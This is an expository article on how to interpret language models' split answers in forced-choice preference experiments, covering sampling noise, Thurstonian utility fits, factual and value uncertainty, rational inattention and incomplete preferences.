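# Uncertainty and preference strength in the choices of language models

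## What does a split between two options look like, and what could it mean?

Researchers who want to know what a language model values usually ask it to make choices. The common format is the forced choice, a question that describes two outcomes, labels them A and B, and allows only "A" or "B" as an answer. The model's answer can vary between repetitions, so researchers ask the same question many times. An option's choice share is the fraction of answers that pick it.

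Suppose a model has to choose between "a malaria programme receives $1 million" and "a school-meals programme receives $1 million", and it picks the malaria programme in 60% of its answers. The model could slightly prefer the malaria programme, have no preference at all, or care a great deal about the difference but know little about what either programme achieves. A foundation that used the model to sort grant applications would want to know which explanation is right, because better evidence would settle the choices of an ill-informed model, while a model that knows the facts and is close to indifferent would keep splitting its choices.

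In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), saying that a model has preferences means only that it behaves as if preference orderings had produced its answers. The experiments do not require the model to have feelings or even a stored ranking.

### Why the answer varies

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. When nearly all the probability falls on "A" and "B", the chance of an "A" is

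$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)/\tau}}$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the two scores and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that the person running the model chooses. A score gap of 0.405 gives 60% at temperature 1. The same gap gives 69% at temperature 0.5 and 88% at 0.2, and as the temperature approaches 0 the share approaches 100%.

Economists have long used this formula for human choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that it is exactly a random utility model, in which choices maximise utility plus a random term. The score takes the place of utility, and the temperature sets the size of the random term. As Buchanan and Foster acknowledge, the score gap measures the model's true strength of preference only if scores rise in a straight line with utilities, at the same rate in every prompt. Their tests on investment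 choices give some reason to doubt this assumption, since adding a third, plainly inferior asset could shift the measured strength of preference between the original two.

### Beliefs, utilities and the size of a preference

In decision theory, an agent's belief is the probability it gives to a statement about the world, and its utility for an outcome is a number measuring how much it values that outcome. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability the agent gives to each.

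Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.7 that the malaria money will be well spent, which it values at 10, and with probability 0.3 that the money will be wasted, which it values at 0. The malaria option has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. If the school meals are certain to be worth 6, the agent picks the malaria option. If its probability that the malaria money will be well spent falls to 0.5, that option's expected utility drops to 5 and the agent picks the school meals, even though it values every result exactly as before.

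Preference strength is the size of the utility gap between two options, which is 1 in the first case. A ranking alone does not determine the size of this gap, because the numbers 7 and 6 represent the same ranking as 700 and 6. But if an agent maximises expected utility, its choices between gambles determine its utilities except for the zero point and the unit, which are also what differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. It then makes sense to call one gap twice as large as another.

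An agent without a strict preference between two options may be indifferent or have an incomplete preference. An indifferent agent values the options equally, so any small improvement to one decides the choice. An agent with an incomplete preference neither prefers one option nor values them equally.

An agent with settled beliefs and utilities would pick malaria every time, whether the utility gap was 1 or one thousandth. So if a model picks malaria 60% of the time, something must vary between its answers, and it is hard to identify what.

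### The standard procedure

Most current work follows *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, February 2025), a paper led by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. The team wrote 500 outcomes as short texts. Some are trivial ("You receive a kayak"), some are grave (an asteroid devastates the Earth), and some concern AI systems. The prompt presents two of them as observations about the world and asks, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The word "implied" leaves the model to fill in whatever else would be true.

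For most experiments, the team sampled each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0, then swapped the two outcomes and sampled ten more times. This gives 20 answers per pair and cancels any bias towards one answer letter. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so an algorithm picks which pairs to use. It mostly picks pairs whose utilities look close and pairs with outcomes that it has compared only a few times. At the default setting in the version that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, it picks about 9,000 pairs.

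The next step turns shares into utilities. The paper uses a model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. Each outcome gets a bell curve of possible utilities with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each answer is treated as a contest between one random draw from each curve:

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

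Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ that best reproduce all the observed shares. Mazeika and colleagues take μ to be the outcome's utility and σ² to be the variance of that utility.

In the malaria example, a share of 60% means that the gap in μ is about a quarter of the combined spread. Means of 0.50 and 0.25 with both variances at 0.5 would give this share, since the gap is 0.25, the combined spread is √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1, and Φ(0.25) is 0.60. Means of 2 and 1 with both variances at 8 would give the same share, with a gap four times as large. Comparisons with other outcomes narrow down the possibilities, since an outcome with a large σ produces split choices against many of its neighbours, but they never supply an absolute unit. They also don't show how much of the spread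 comes from unstable estimates of the facts and how much from unstable values, since both would widen the curves.

The team found that the fitted means at different temperatures correlate above 0.99 for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. This is good evidence that the ranking holds across temperatures, but weak evidence about preference strength, because the correlation would stay the same if every gap between the means shrank by the same factor.

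### From decisiveness to completeness

The paper's "average confidence" is the share of choices that go to the more popular option, averaged over all the pairs asked. It rises with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as "a form of emerging completeness", meaning that larger models have preferences between more pairs of outcomes. They add that a model could be decisive even if its preferences were arranged at random, but they give two findings as evidence against this. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fall below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, and the fitted utilities predict choices left out of the fitting.

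That evidence shows that the choices are coherent, but it is weaker evidence that the preferences are complete. Completeness requires that an agent either prefer one of any two outcomes or be indifferent between them, so an agent that was exactly indifferent about everything would have complete preferences and still split every pair evenly. The graph's axis also allows another explanation, because MMLU tests knowledge. A model that knows more about malaria nets and school attendance will estimate their effects more consistently, so its choices would become more decisive, and no less orderly, without any change in what it values.

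Later work has mostly continued to treat how often a model picks an option as a measure of how strongly it prefers that option, and sometimes defines preference strength this way. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and made each model carry out the task it chose. They define preference strength as the average distance of the fitted choice probabilities from an even split, and find that it rises with capability.

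Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, use a closely related measure they call μ-decisiveness. It is the average of |2P − 1| over pairs, so a 60% share scores 0.2 and a unanimous one scores 1. After they trained the model Qwen3-14B on invented documents, its score fell from 0.65 to 0.33. They count this as damage to preferences and treat the measure as independent of belief. But the same training also made some of the model's beliefs less accurate. For example, it gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3% before the training. Some of the lost decisiveness could therefore come from confusion about the world.

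A model can also choose one option almost every time and still rank outcomes inconsistently. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote better and worse versions of each, making a series of seven steps. They then compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, using 20 answers per pair at temperature 0. Most shares were near 0 or 1, as one would expect at that temperature. But only 59.5% of the series, averaged over 16 model configurations, had a share that never dropped as the outcome improved. Larger models were not consistently better. With reasoning switched off, the figure was 25% for the smallest GPT-5.4 model, 54% for the middle one and 41% for the largest. A single small dip is enough to fail this test, so these figures somewhat overstate the inconsistency, but they are still evidence against treating a lopsided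 share as proof that an outcome has a firm place in a ranking.

### How little twenty answers establish

Before anyone interprets a 60% share, there is the matter of whether it is 60%. Twelve answers out of twenty are compatible with a wide range of underlying probabilities. The Wilson interval, a standard tool for proportions, puts the limits for a share $\hat p$ from $n$ answers at

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

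with $z$ = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For $\hat p$ = 0.6 and $n$ = 20 the centre is 0.584 and the half-width 0.197, so the interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.78. The model might lean towards school meals, or it might pick malaria three times in four. (The formula also treats the twenty answers as alike. Ten come from each order of the options, and six plus six is different evidence from ten plus two.)

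If you toss a fair coin twenty times, there is about a 50% chance that one side or the other will come up at least twelve times. In the conference version of *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues ran their procedure on a dummy that answered "A" or "B" at random, and its average confidence was 58.7%. So with twenty answers per pair, a 60–40 majority is roughly what a typical pair looks like when the answers are random. Small samples can easily explain a single 60–40 pair, but they cannot explain the paper's general result, since GPT-4o averaged 90.3%.

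Some studies use even fewer answers. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 about each pair ten times, five in each order. Six out of ten gives an interval from 0.31 to 0.83. With more answers, the interval for the same proportion narrows. It runs from 0.50 to 0.69 for 60 out of 100, which barely excludes an even split, and from 0.57 to 0.63 for 600 out of 1,000.

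The Thurstonian fit recovers some precision because it pools answers across pairs. With 9,000 pairs, each outcome appears in about 36, so some 700 answers bear on its μ. The gain depends on the fitted model being roughly true, and Chawla and colleagues have evidence that it often is not. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks, from comparing city populations to choosing whom a runaway car should hit. In nearly every combination of model and task, a single ranking with the same noise on every item could not account for the pattern of shares. The Thurstonian fit is more flexible, since each outcome has its own σ, and it could account for some of these violations. It could not account for a cycle of majority choices like the one they found in GPT-OSS 20B, which mostly chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over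 the athlete.

### What could lie behind a true 60%

Suppose a thousand answers have established that a model chooses the malaria programme 60% of the time. The interpretation closest to the Thurstonian fit is that the model slightly prefers the malaria programme, but noise in its answers sometimes outweighs the difference. The size of that difference depends on the amount of noise. Chawla and colleagues let a model answer at random with probability α and follow its ranking otherwise, because models pressed on hard ethical questions sometimes state that they are picking randomly. If α is 0.8, a model that favours malaria every time it follows its ranking chooses it 0.4 + 0.2 = 60% of the time, so its preference could be very strong.

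The model may also be indifferent, with noise deciding its choice. Indifference with an unbiased coin would give 50%, so an uneven split needs some source of bias. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) suggest in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that a model without a clear preference, when it has to name one of two countries, may choose based on surface associations with the names. Similarly, "malaria" may simply appear more often than "school meals" near words of praise for charities.

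Factual uncertainty is uncertainty about the world or about an option's consequences. It may concern, for example, how many deaths a million dollars of malaria work prevents, and the model's estimate may be high in some answers and low in others.

A split can come from ambiguity in the wording. The million could be a single payment or a yearly one, and it could be new money or money taken from another programme. If the model fills in these details differently each time, every answer can be a firm choice, but between different pairs of outcomes.

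A model can also have value uncertainty, even when it knows the facts. It might know exactly how many lives one programme saves and how many years of schooling the other adds, but be unsure which result is better by its own values. A model with an incomplete preference has no ranking to be unsure about. A small improvement to one option, such as an extra $1,000 for the school meals, would decide the matter for an indifferent model but not for a model with an incomplete preference. A forced choice gives the model no way to report an incomplete preference, so the data shows an "A" or a "B" like any other.

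Shifts in persona and sampling settings also produce splits. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted separate utilities for seven personas and found that no two correlated above 0.51. Changing the temperature alone also changes the share of choices each option gets.

Several of these explanations can apply at once. Graham and colleagues tried to remove two of them, ambiguity and indifference, by writing 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or obvious good answers, and by letting models reason and reply in their own words. Over 20 samples per question, the standard OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 incompatible positions, where 1 would be perfect consistency. Some of the variation in ordinary forced-choice tests may therefore come from the questions. However, consistency is easier when the answer is obvious, and the choice between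 malaria and school meals has no obvious answer.

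## How can uncertainty about facts produce the same split as a weak preference?

An agent with settled beliefs and utilities doesn't split its choices, even when it knows almost nothing about the facts. Suppose that in the malaria example well-spent money is still worth 10 and wasted money 0, but the school meals are now worth 5. If the model assigns probability p to the malaria money being well spent, the malaria option is worth 10p. When p is 0.51, that comes to 5.1, so the model chooses malaria in every one of a thousand answers.

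Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that expected-utility maximisers switch from one action to another at a threshold in their beliefs, which here is 0.5. This is easy to miss because it seems natural for an unsure agent to waver.

So factual uncertainty can produce a 60% share only through some further mechanism. At least four can do this, and each gives 60% with ordinary numbers.

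### Noise on a small expected gap

If p is 0.54, the malaria option has an expected utility of 5.4 and the school meals have 5, a gap of 0.4. If the model's scores for the two answer letters also differ by 0.4, the model picks malaria about 60% of the time when sampled at temperature 1.

A different model has no uncertainty about what the malaria programme will deliver, which is worth exactly 5.4. The gap is again 0.4 and the share 60%.

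This other model has a weak preference in the ordinary sense, since nothing it could learn would make the choice matter more. The uncertain model would gain 5 by picking malaria if the money is well spent and lose 5 if it isn't. If it were told which was true, it would pick malaria 99.3% of the time in the first case and 0.7% in the second. Its choices split only because the large possible gain and loss average out to a small expected gap, which the noise can overturn.

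### Beliefs that change between answers

The choice itself may contain no noise at all. Suppose the model always picks the option with the higher expected utility but arrives at a different estimate of p each time, and the estimates follow a bell curve around 0.525 with a standard deviation of 0.1. It picks malaria whenever the estimate is above 0.5, which happens with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.525-0.5}{0.1}\right) = \Phi(0.25) = 0.60$$

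The expected gap in utility is 10p − 5, which averages 0.25 with a standard deviation of 1. The earlier Thurstonian example had the same gap and combined spread, but here the spread comes entirely from unstable beliefs. If the same estimates concerned outcomes worth 100, 0 and 50, the gap would average 2.5 with a standard deviation of 10. The share would still be 60%, although ten times as much would be at stake.

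Whether a language model can behave this way depends on how it answers. Buchanan and Foster treat an open-weight model's scores as deterministic for a fixed prompt, so a model that replies with a single letter cannot form a new estimate for each reply. The estimate can change if the model writes out its reasoning first, since one sampled chain of reasoning may mention a successful malaria campaign and another a corrupt one. It can also change if the prompt does, for example when researchers swap the order of the options. In the usual single-letter test, changing beliefs could therefore explain why the two orders give different shares, but not why ten answers to an identical prompt are split.

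### Answering in proportion to belief

A model might also answer "A" with a probability equal to its confidence that "A" is the right answer, which psychologists call probability matching. If it is 60% confident that malaria will turn out better, it would then choose malaria 60% of the time.

For an expected-utility maximiser this would be a mistake. At p = 0.6, choosing malaria every time has an expected utility of 6, while matching averages 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6. Still, there is a reason to expect something like it from language models. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If "A" follows some kind of question 60% of the time and the model gives it probability q, the average penalty is

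$$-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at q = 0.6. Later stages of training reward other things and may destroy the match, and so does any temperature other than 1.

A matching model's share measures only how confident it is that malaria is better. A model that is 60% confident would give the same split of answers whether it thought malaria was slightly better or enormously better.

### Information that costs something

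In economics, a rationally inattentive agent could learn more about its options but stops when further information isn't worth acquiring. Matějka and McKay model such an agent in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*. It starts with a prior belief about the payoffs, decides what to investigate and how precisely, and then picks the option with the highest expected payoff. Acquiring information reduces the agent's payoff by λ times the expected fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain a belief is. This can be thought of as a fixed fee for each yes-or-no question the agent asks.

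They prove that if the true payoffs are $v_1, \dots, v_N$, the best strategy picks option i with probability

$$P_i(v) = \frac{P_i^0\, e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j^0\, e^{v_j/\lambda}}$$

Here $P_i^0$ is the agent's overall probability of picking option i, averaged over all the payoffs it thought possible at the start. If the agent cannot distinguish the options beforehand, these probabilities are equal and cancel. This leaves the ordinary logit formula, which is also used for token sampling, with λ in place of the temperature.

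Suppose the agent knows that one programme is worth 10 and the other 5, and thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. With λ = 12.3, it picks the better programme with probability 1/(1 + e^(−5/12.3)) = 0.60. It gives up about 0.25 units of value for information that raises its expected payoff from 7.5 to 8. If the malaria programme is the better one, the agent chooses it 60% of the time, even though it values the better programme by 5 more and every choice follows the evidence it gathered.

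When the payoffs are equal, the formula reduces to the weight $P_i^0$, so an agent that starts out with a better opinion of malaria programmes could pick one 60% of the time even when the two programmes are worth the same.

Other models compete with rational inattention to explain how choices actually come about. The economist Woodford found that another model with limited information fitted experimental choice frequencies and reaction times better. But the logit formula can arise without any random error in the agent's evaluation of its options, so a 60% split need not reflect such error.

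Yamin and colleagues put noisy and inattentive agents into one family. An agent in this family sets its choice probabilities q so as to maximise

$$\sum_a q_a \, \text{EU}_a - C(q)$$

where $\text{EU}_a$ is the expected utility of action a and C is a penalty that depends on the probabilities. One choice of C gives the logit formula. Another penalises departures from a default policy. The family also includes every random utility model and common versions of rational inattention.

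Penalised maximising can also produce probability matching, as long as the stakes don't change. Suppose an agent values a right answer at 1 and a wrong one at 0, and its penalty is half the sum of the squared choice probabilities. If it believes "A" is right with probability p, it does best by choosing "A" with probability p. So at a single level of stakes, researchers couldn't tell matching from this kind of penalised maximising, even if they knew the model's belief for every question and its choice probabilities matched those beliefs perfectly.

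In practice researchers don't know a model's beliefs either. In four medical settings, Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate context, for a decision about the same patient. The decisions carried some information about the true diagnosis that the stated probabilities left out. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models, but a reported belief may still differ slightly from the one behind the choice.

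### When easy comparisons look like strong preferences

Information can also be better for some pairs than for others. Natenzon (2019), in *Random Choice and Learning*, models an agent that is still learning what each option is worth to it. The agent receives a noisy signal of each utility, combines the signals with a prior belief, and picks the option with the highest resulting estimate. For two options with utilities μ₁ and μ₂, the share of the first is

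$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{t}\,(\mu_1-\mu_2)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1-r}}\right)$$

where t is the precision of the signals and r is the correlation between their errors. The correlation stands for similarity. If two options are alike, the agent tends to misjudge both in the same direction, so the errors cancel in the comparison. It is easier to see which of two triangles has the larger area when they have nearly the same shape.

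A utility gap of 0.35 gives a 60% share when the precision t is 1 and the correlation r between the two options is 0. A gap of 3.5 gives the same share if t falls to 0.01, as does a gap of 0.035 if t stays at 1 and r rises to 0.99.

Natenzon (2016), in *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*, fits the model to data on the mating choices of túngara frogs. The biologists Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan played male calls through speakers and recorded which one each female approached. These are the results for pairs of calls, with the utility gaps and correlations that Natenzon estimated:

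| Pair | Share of the first call | Estimated utility gap | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 84% | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| B over C | 69% | 2.5 | 0.00 |
| B over A | 63% | 1.5 | 0.15 |

A and C have the smallest gap but the most lopsided share, because they are so easy to compare. If language models work anything like this, a model might choose very consistently between two kinds of mosquito net but split its choices between malaria and school meals, even if it cared much more about the second choice.

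The frogs' choices also broke a rule of all random utility models, that adding an option never makes an existing one more popular. When all three calls were available, A's share rose from 37% to 55%. On the learning account, A gains because it clearly beats C, which is evidence that A is good, while B has no such easy comparison in its favour. The learning model has seven parameters for six independent shares, so a close fit is weak evidence on its own. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which C was present but unavailable. Without using data from that test, the model correctly predicted that 61% would pick A, while the best random utility model predicted 42%.

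### What happens when the stakes rise

In plain decision theory, multiplying every utility by ten has no effect, because the unit is arbitrary. It can have an effect here because the noise in an answer, or the utility the model gives up to get information, does not grow with the other utilities. If each outcome were worth ten times as much to the model and its beliefs stayed the same, the malaria example would have utilities of 100, 0 and 50.

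| What produces the split | Original share | Share with utilities ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise on an expected gap of 0.4 | 60% | 98% |
| A belief that varies around 0.525 | 60% | 60% |
| Probability matching at a belief of 0.6 | 60% | 60% |
| Information at a fixed price | 60% | 98% |
| A fixed amount of information | 60% | 60% |

Suppose every payoff is multiplied by ten. If the noise in the choice stays fixed, the utility gap between the options grows from 0.4 to 4, and the logit formula gives a 0.98 probability of choosing the option with higher utility. If the split instead comes from a belief that varies between trials, it stays the same, because the belief crosses the threshold of 0.5 exactly as often as before. The split also stays the same if the model chooses each option with a probability equal to its belief that the option is better, since that probability doesn't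 depend on the size of the payoffs.

Matějka and McKay show that when information is costly, multiplying all payoffs by a constant has the same effect as dividing the cost of information by that constant. The agent investigates more when more is at stake, so it chooses better. They contrast this with an earlier version of the theory, in which the agent can process only a fixed amount of information. That agent already makes the best use of the information it can process, so larger payoffs don't improve its choices and the share doesn't change.

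The fixed version seems to better describe a language model that has to reply with a single letter, because such a model does roughly the same amount of computation however important the question is. A model that reasons at length before answering could do more computation on important questions, so the version with a fixed price might describe it better.

Raising the stakes is therefore a useful test, but it doesn't distinguish weak preferences from uncertain ones. A model that is certain of getting 5.4 or 5 would move to 98% if these became 54 and 50, just like the model with a 54% chance of 10. A share that stays at 60% also has several possible explanations. The model may be indifferent but biased towards one answer, since ten times a gap of zero is still zero. Or it may answer at random 80% of the time and choose malaria the rest of the time.

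It is also hard to multiply a utility by ten. Ten million dollars may be worth less than ten times as much as one million, and a malaria programme that can spend one million well might waste ten million, so raising the amount would change the belief as well as the payoff. Experiments that state the payoffs and keep the evidence the same avoid the worst of these problems.

### The best case for reading shares as preference strengths

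If the prompt states all the relevant facts, factual uncertainty affects the choice much less, and a choice share is more likely to reflect preference strength. Buchanan and Foster's prompts come close to this. Each offers two investment portfolios and gives only an expected return and a standard deviation for each, for instance 5% and 10% against 12% and 20%. The portfolios are still risky, but the prompt states how risky, so the model doesn't have to estimate it. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models, reading the scores directly for the seven with open weights and relying mostly on repeated sampling for the five proprietary ones.

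In symbols, the straight-line relation that they assume between scores and utilities is

$$u_i = \kappa V_i + \zeta$$

where $V_i$ is the utility of the portfolio and ζ is a quantity that all tokens in the prompt share, so that it drops out of every comparison. The constant scale κ converts utility into score units. For the utility itself they use

$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$$

with μ the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the model's aversion to risk.

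This simple formula accounts for between 89% and 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' score gaps, after averaging over the two orders of the options. The gaps also vary in size as expected. They average 6.1 when one portfolio has both the higher return and the lower risk, 4.2 when the model has to trade return against risk, and 1.8 when the two portfolios have equal estimated utility. Buchanan and Foster also trained a small Llama model to have a β of 0.0045, and their method recovered 0.00456 from choices not used in training. So the score gaps contain a graded signal about the options, and the method can find a known preference.

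To treat the gaps as stable utility differences, one needs more than a good fit. Buchanan and Foster set out six restrictions and score each model on them, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Restriction | What it requires | Range over the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The answer is one of the permitted letters | 0.76–1.00 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with more return and less risk gets the larger share | 1.00 |
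| Continuity | A portfolio that improves gradually from worse to better passes a point of indifference | 1.00 |
| Transitivity | Choices between pairs do not form cycles | 0.86–1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal shares | 0.00–0.84 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a portfolio that is worse than both others leaves the odds between them unchanged | 0.12–0.92 |

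(Completeness here concerns only the format of the answer, so a model can score 1 and still have incomplete preferences.)

The models do very well on monotonicity, continuity and transitivity, which concern the order of the options, but badly on reflexivity and independence, which concern the size of the gaps between them. Nine of the twelve models score below 0.1 on reflexivity, which means they almost always pick the same letter when both letters stand for the same portfolio. Gemma 4 has the lowest independence score, 0.12, which means that adding a plainly worse portfolio changes its odds of choosing one of the original two over the other by a factor of about 15. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the intensity of their preferences is not.

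A failure of independence is not always a defect, because a third option can give an agent that is still learning information about the other two. But the prompt already describes these portfolios in full. The models with the largest shifts also tend to have a strong bias towards one position, which suggests that the menu's layout is at least partly responsible. Gemma 2 is one exception, since it treats identical portfolios fairly evenly and still does poorly on independence.

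Position affects choices most in the pairs where a 60% share is likely. Buchanan and Foster counted how often an open-weight model picked the same position after they swapped the two portfolios. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded one against the other, and in 42% of those between portfolios of equal estimated utility. Averaging over both orders removes a constant bias, but the bias in several models varied with the difficulty of the choice.

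The scale κ causes a different problem because, as Buchanan and Foster note, no single pair of options can separate it from preference strength. It ranges from 0.039 for the smaller Llama model to 1.482 for Gemma 4, so a utility gap of 1 gives a share of 51% for the Llama model and 81% for Gemma 4. This doesn't mean that Gemma 4 cares about returns almost forty times as much. Buchanan and Foster trained three otherwise identical models towards the same utility function, with κ set to 1, 2 and 4, and measured 1.00, 2.00 and 3.99 afterwards. With these scales, a utility gap of 0.4 would give shares of 60%, 69% and 83%, even though all three models would have the same preferences over portfolios.

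Within one model, a constant κ would at least allow comparisons between pairs, but even these comparisons are doubtful when the wording changes. When Buchanan and Foster rephrased the instructions for Qwen3-8B in more neutral terms, its κ fell from 0.31 to 0.19, while its risk aversion barely changed. For a utility gap of 2, the preferred option's share would fall from 65% to 59%.

Reasoning also changes the scale. κ rose in all four models that Buchanan and Foster allowed to explain themselves before choosing, and in the small Llama model it rose almost fivefold. A model that has already argued for option A in writing will probably answer "A" whether or not the argument was good, so the rise in κ may not mean that the models had become better informed, as a theory of costly information would predict. The estimated position bias also grew in all four models.

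Even perfect scores on all six restrictions would not show whether a split comes partly from uncertainty about facts. κ multiplies the value of an option given the model's beliefs, which is an expected utility when the option's results are uncertain. The portfolio prompts include the risks, which fixes most of the relevant beliefs. A prompt about malaria and school meals leaves them open, so a score gap of 0.4 could come from comparing a sure 5 with either a sure 5.4 or a 54% chance of 10 and otherwise 0. To tell which, a researcher would need to know the model's beliefs, or at least have enough choices in which beliefs and values vary separately to estimate both.

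## How does being unsure which outcome is better differ from slightly preferring one?

Suppose a model knows all the consequences of both programmes. The malaria money will prevent 200 deaths, and the school meals will give 10,000 children an extra year at school. If the model picks malaria 60% of the time, a weak preference seems the most obvious of three possible explanations.

A model with a weak preference judges the two programmes almost equally good. A model with value uncertainty may be confident that one programme is much better but unsure which, because it gives some probability to a view on which preventing deaths matters far more and some to a view on which the schooling does. A model with an incomplete preference has no ranking of the deaths against the school years.

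Value uncertainty and incomplete preference are easy to confuse, because a person in either state might say "I can't decide". *Hard Choices Made Harder*, a paper on decision theory for agents who feel torn, treats ambivalence as "conative, not cognitive", meaning a matter of wanting rather than believing. A torn person may also believe that one option is objectively better, but that belief is separate from the ambivalence. An agent with value uncertainty thinks there is an answer it doesn't have, so it has a reason to look for one, whereas an agent with an incomplete preference need not think anything is missing.

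### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers usually separate indifference from incomplete preference by making one option slightly better. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes an attitude that is "insensitive to mild sweetening". Call the malaria programme A, the school meals B, and a slightly better malaria programme A+. An agent with this attitude

1. prefers neither A nor B,
2. prefers A+ to A, and
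3. does not prefer A+ to B.

If the agent valued A and B equally, it would prefer anything better than A, including A+, to B. It doesn't prefer A+ to B, so it doesn't value A and B equally. It also doesn't prefer either of them to the other, so it has no ranking of the two.

The argument depends on preferences carrying over through ties, so that if A+ beats A and A equals B, then A+ beats B. *Small amendment arguments* sets out the exact rationality conditions under which tests of this kind reveal incompleteness, and shows that improving an option is one of three versions that lead to the same conclusion. A language model may not meet these conditions, and one that breaks them could show all three attitudes even if it ranked every pair.

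Philosophers also dispute what the argument establishes. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal, a relation she calls parity. Mozart and Michelangelo are a standard example, since neither seems the greater artist, and a slightly better Mozart would still not clearly be greater than Michelangelo. According to *Parity and Comparability*, Chang argues that none of the usual three relations (better, worse or equal) holds between such items, that the items are still comparable, and that vagueness in words like "better" doesn't explain the result.

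The argument for comparability starts with a painter so bad that Mozart is plainly the greater artist. The painter then improves in small steps, each in a single respect, until the painter is as good as Michelangelo. If no such step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. *Parity and Comparability* objects to the premise about small steps. That premise does look vulnerable, because removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does.

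Whether Chang is right matters little for interpreting choice data. Parity is a relation between the values of things, while the data are used to find out whether a model ranks them. If one of two outcomes were slightly improved, a model that treated them as on a par would still not prefer the improved one, and neither would a model that treated them as incomparable.

Other critics reject the argument itself. Philosophers often use it to show that a rational agent need not have complete preferences. This requires two premises, that the three attitudes above can be rational together and that rational preferences carry over through ties. Gustafsson and Espinoza (2010), in *Conflicting reasons in the small-improvement argument*, reply that these premises conflict, so we should not accept both. To someone who thinks that rational preferences must be complete, holding the three attitudes together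 is a failure to carry a preference through a tie. If the attitudes seem perfectly reasonable together, that could be a reason to doubt the premise about ties rather than the requirement of completeness. In a 2013 article in *Utilitas*, Gustafsson also objects that some of the comparisons may be indeterminate, with no fact about whether A+ is better than B.

These objections concern what rationality permits, and a model can have incomplete preferences even if they are irrational. But the objections do affect how to read the test, because a model whose answers don't change after a small improvement may lack a ranking, or its preferences may not carry over through ties.

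### Why the test needs a choice rule

Value uncertainty complicates the test further. Suppose a model gives equal probability to two views about what matters. A is better than B by 10 on one view and worse by 10 on the other. If A is then improved by 1, it is better by 11 on the first view and worse by 9 on the second.

A model that maximises expected utility, averaging over the two views, gets 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = 1 in favour of A+, so it picks A+ every time. A model that picks whichever option is more likely to be better has no reason to change, because the probability that A+ is better is still one half. A model with an incomplete preference also has no reason to change. On one simple description, it uses both views as standards and ranks two options only when the standards agree, and they still disagree about A+ and B.

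| Agent | A against B | A improved by 1 | A improved by 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that A and B are equal | Either | Always A+ | Always A+ |
| Unsure, maximises expected utility | Either | Always A+ | Always A+ |
| Unsure, picks the option more likely to be better | Either | Either | Always A+ |
| Ranks options only when both standards agree | Either | Either | Always A+ |

So an unsure model can look exactly like an indifferent one or one with an incomplete preference, depending on its choice rule. Larger improvements don't distinguish the last two agents, since both start to pick A+ reliably once the improvement exceeds 10. To infer value uncertainty from this test, a researcher must already know the model's choice rule.

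Both rules for unsure agents face objections. Picking the option more likely to be better ignores how much is at stake. If A is better by 1 with probability 0.51 and worse by 10 with probability 0.49, an agent following this rule picks A, although its expected utility is 4.39 lower. Maximising expected utility takes the stakes into account, but it needs a common scale for the two views. It isn't obvious how the value of preventing a death on a view centred on survival compares with the value of a school year on a view centred on education. Doubling every number on one view wouldn't change that view's ranking of the options, but it could reverse their ranking by average. An agent that can't fix the scale can't take the average, so it may end up without a ranking even though it began with ordinary uncertainty.

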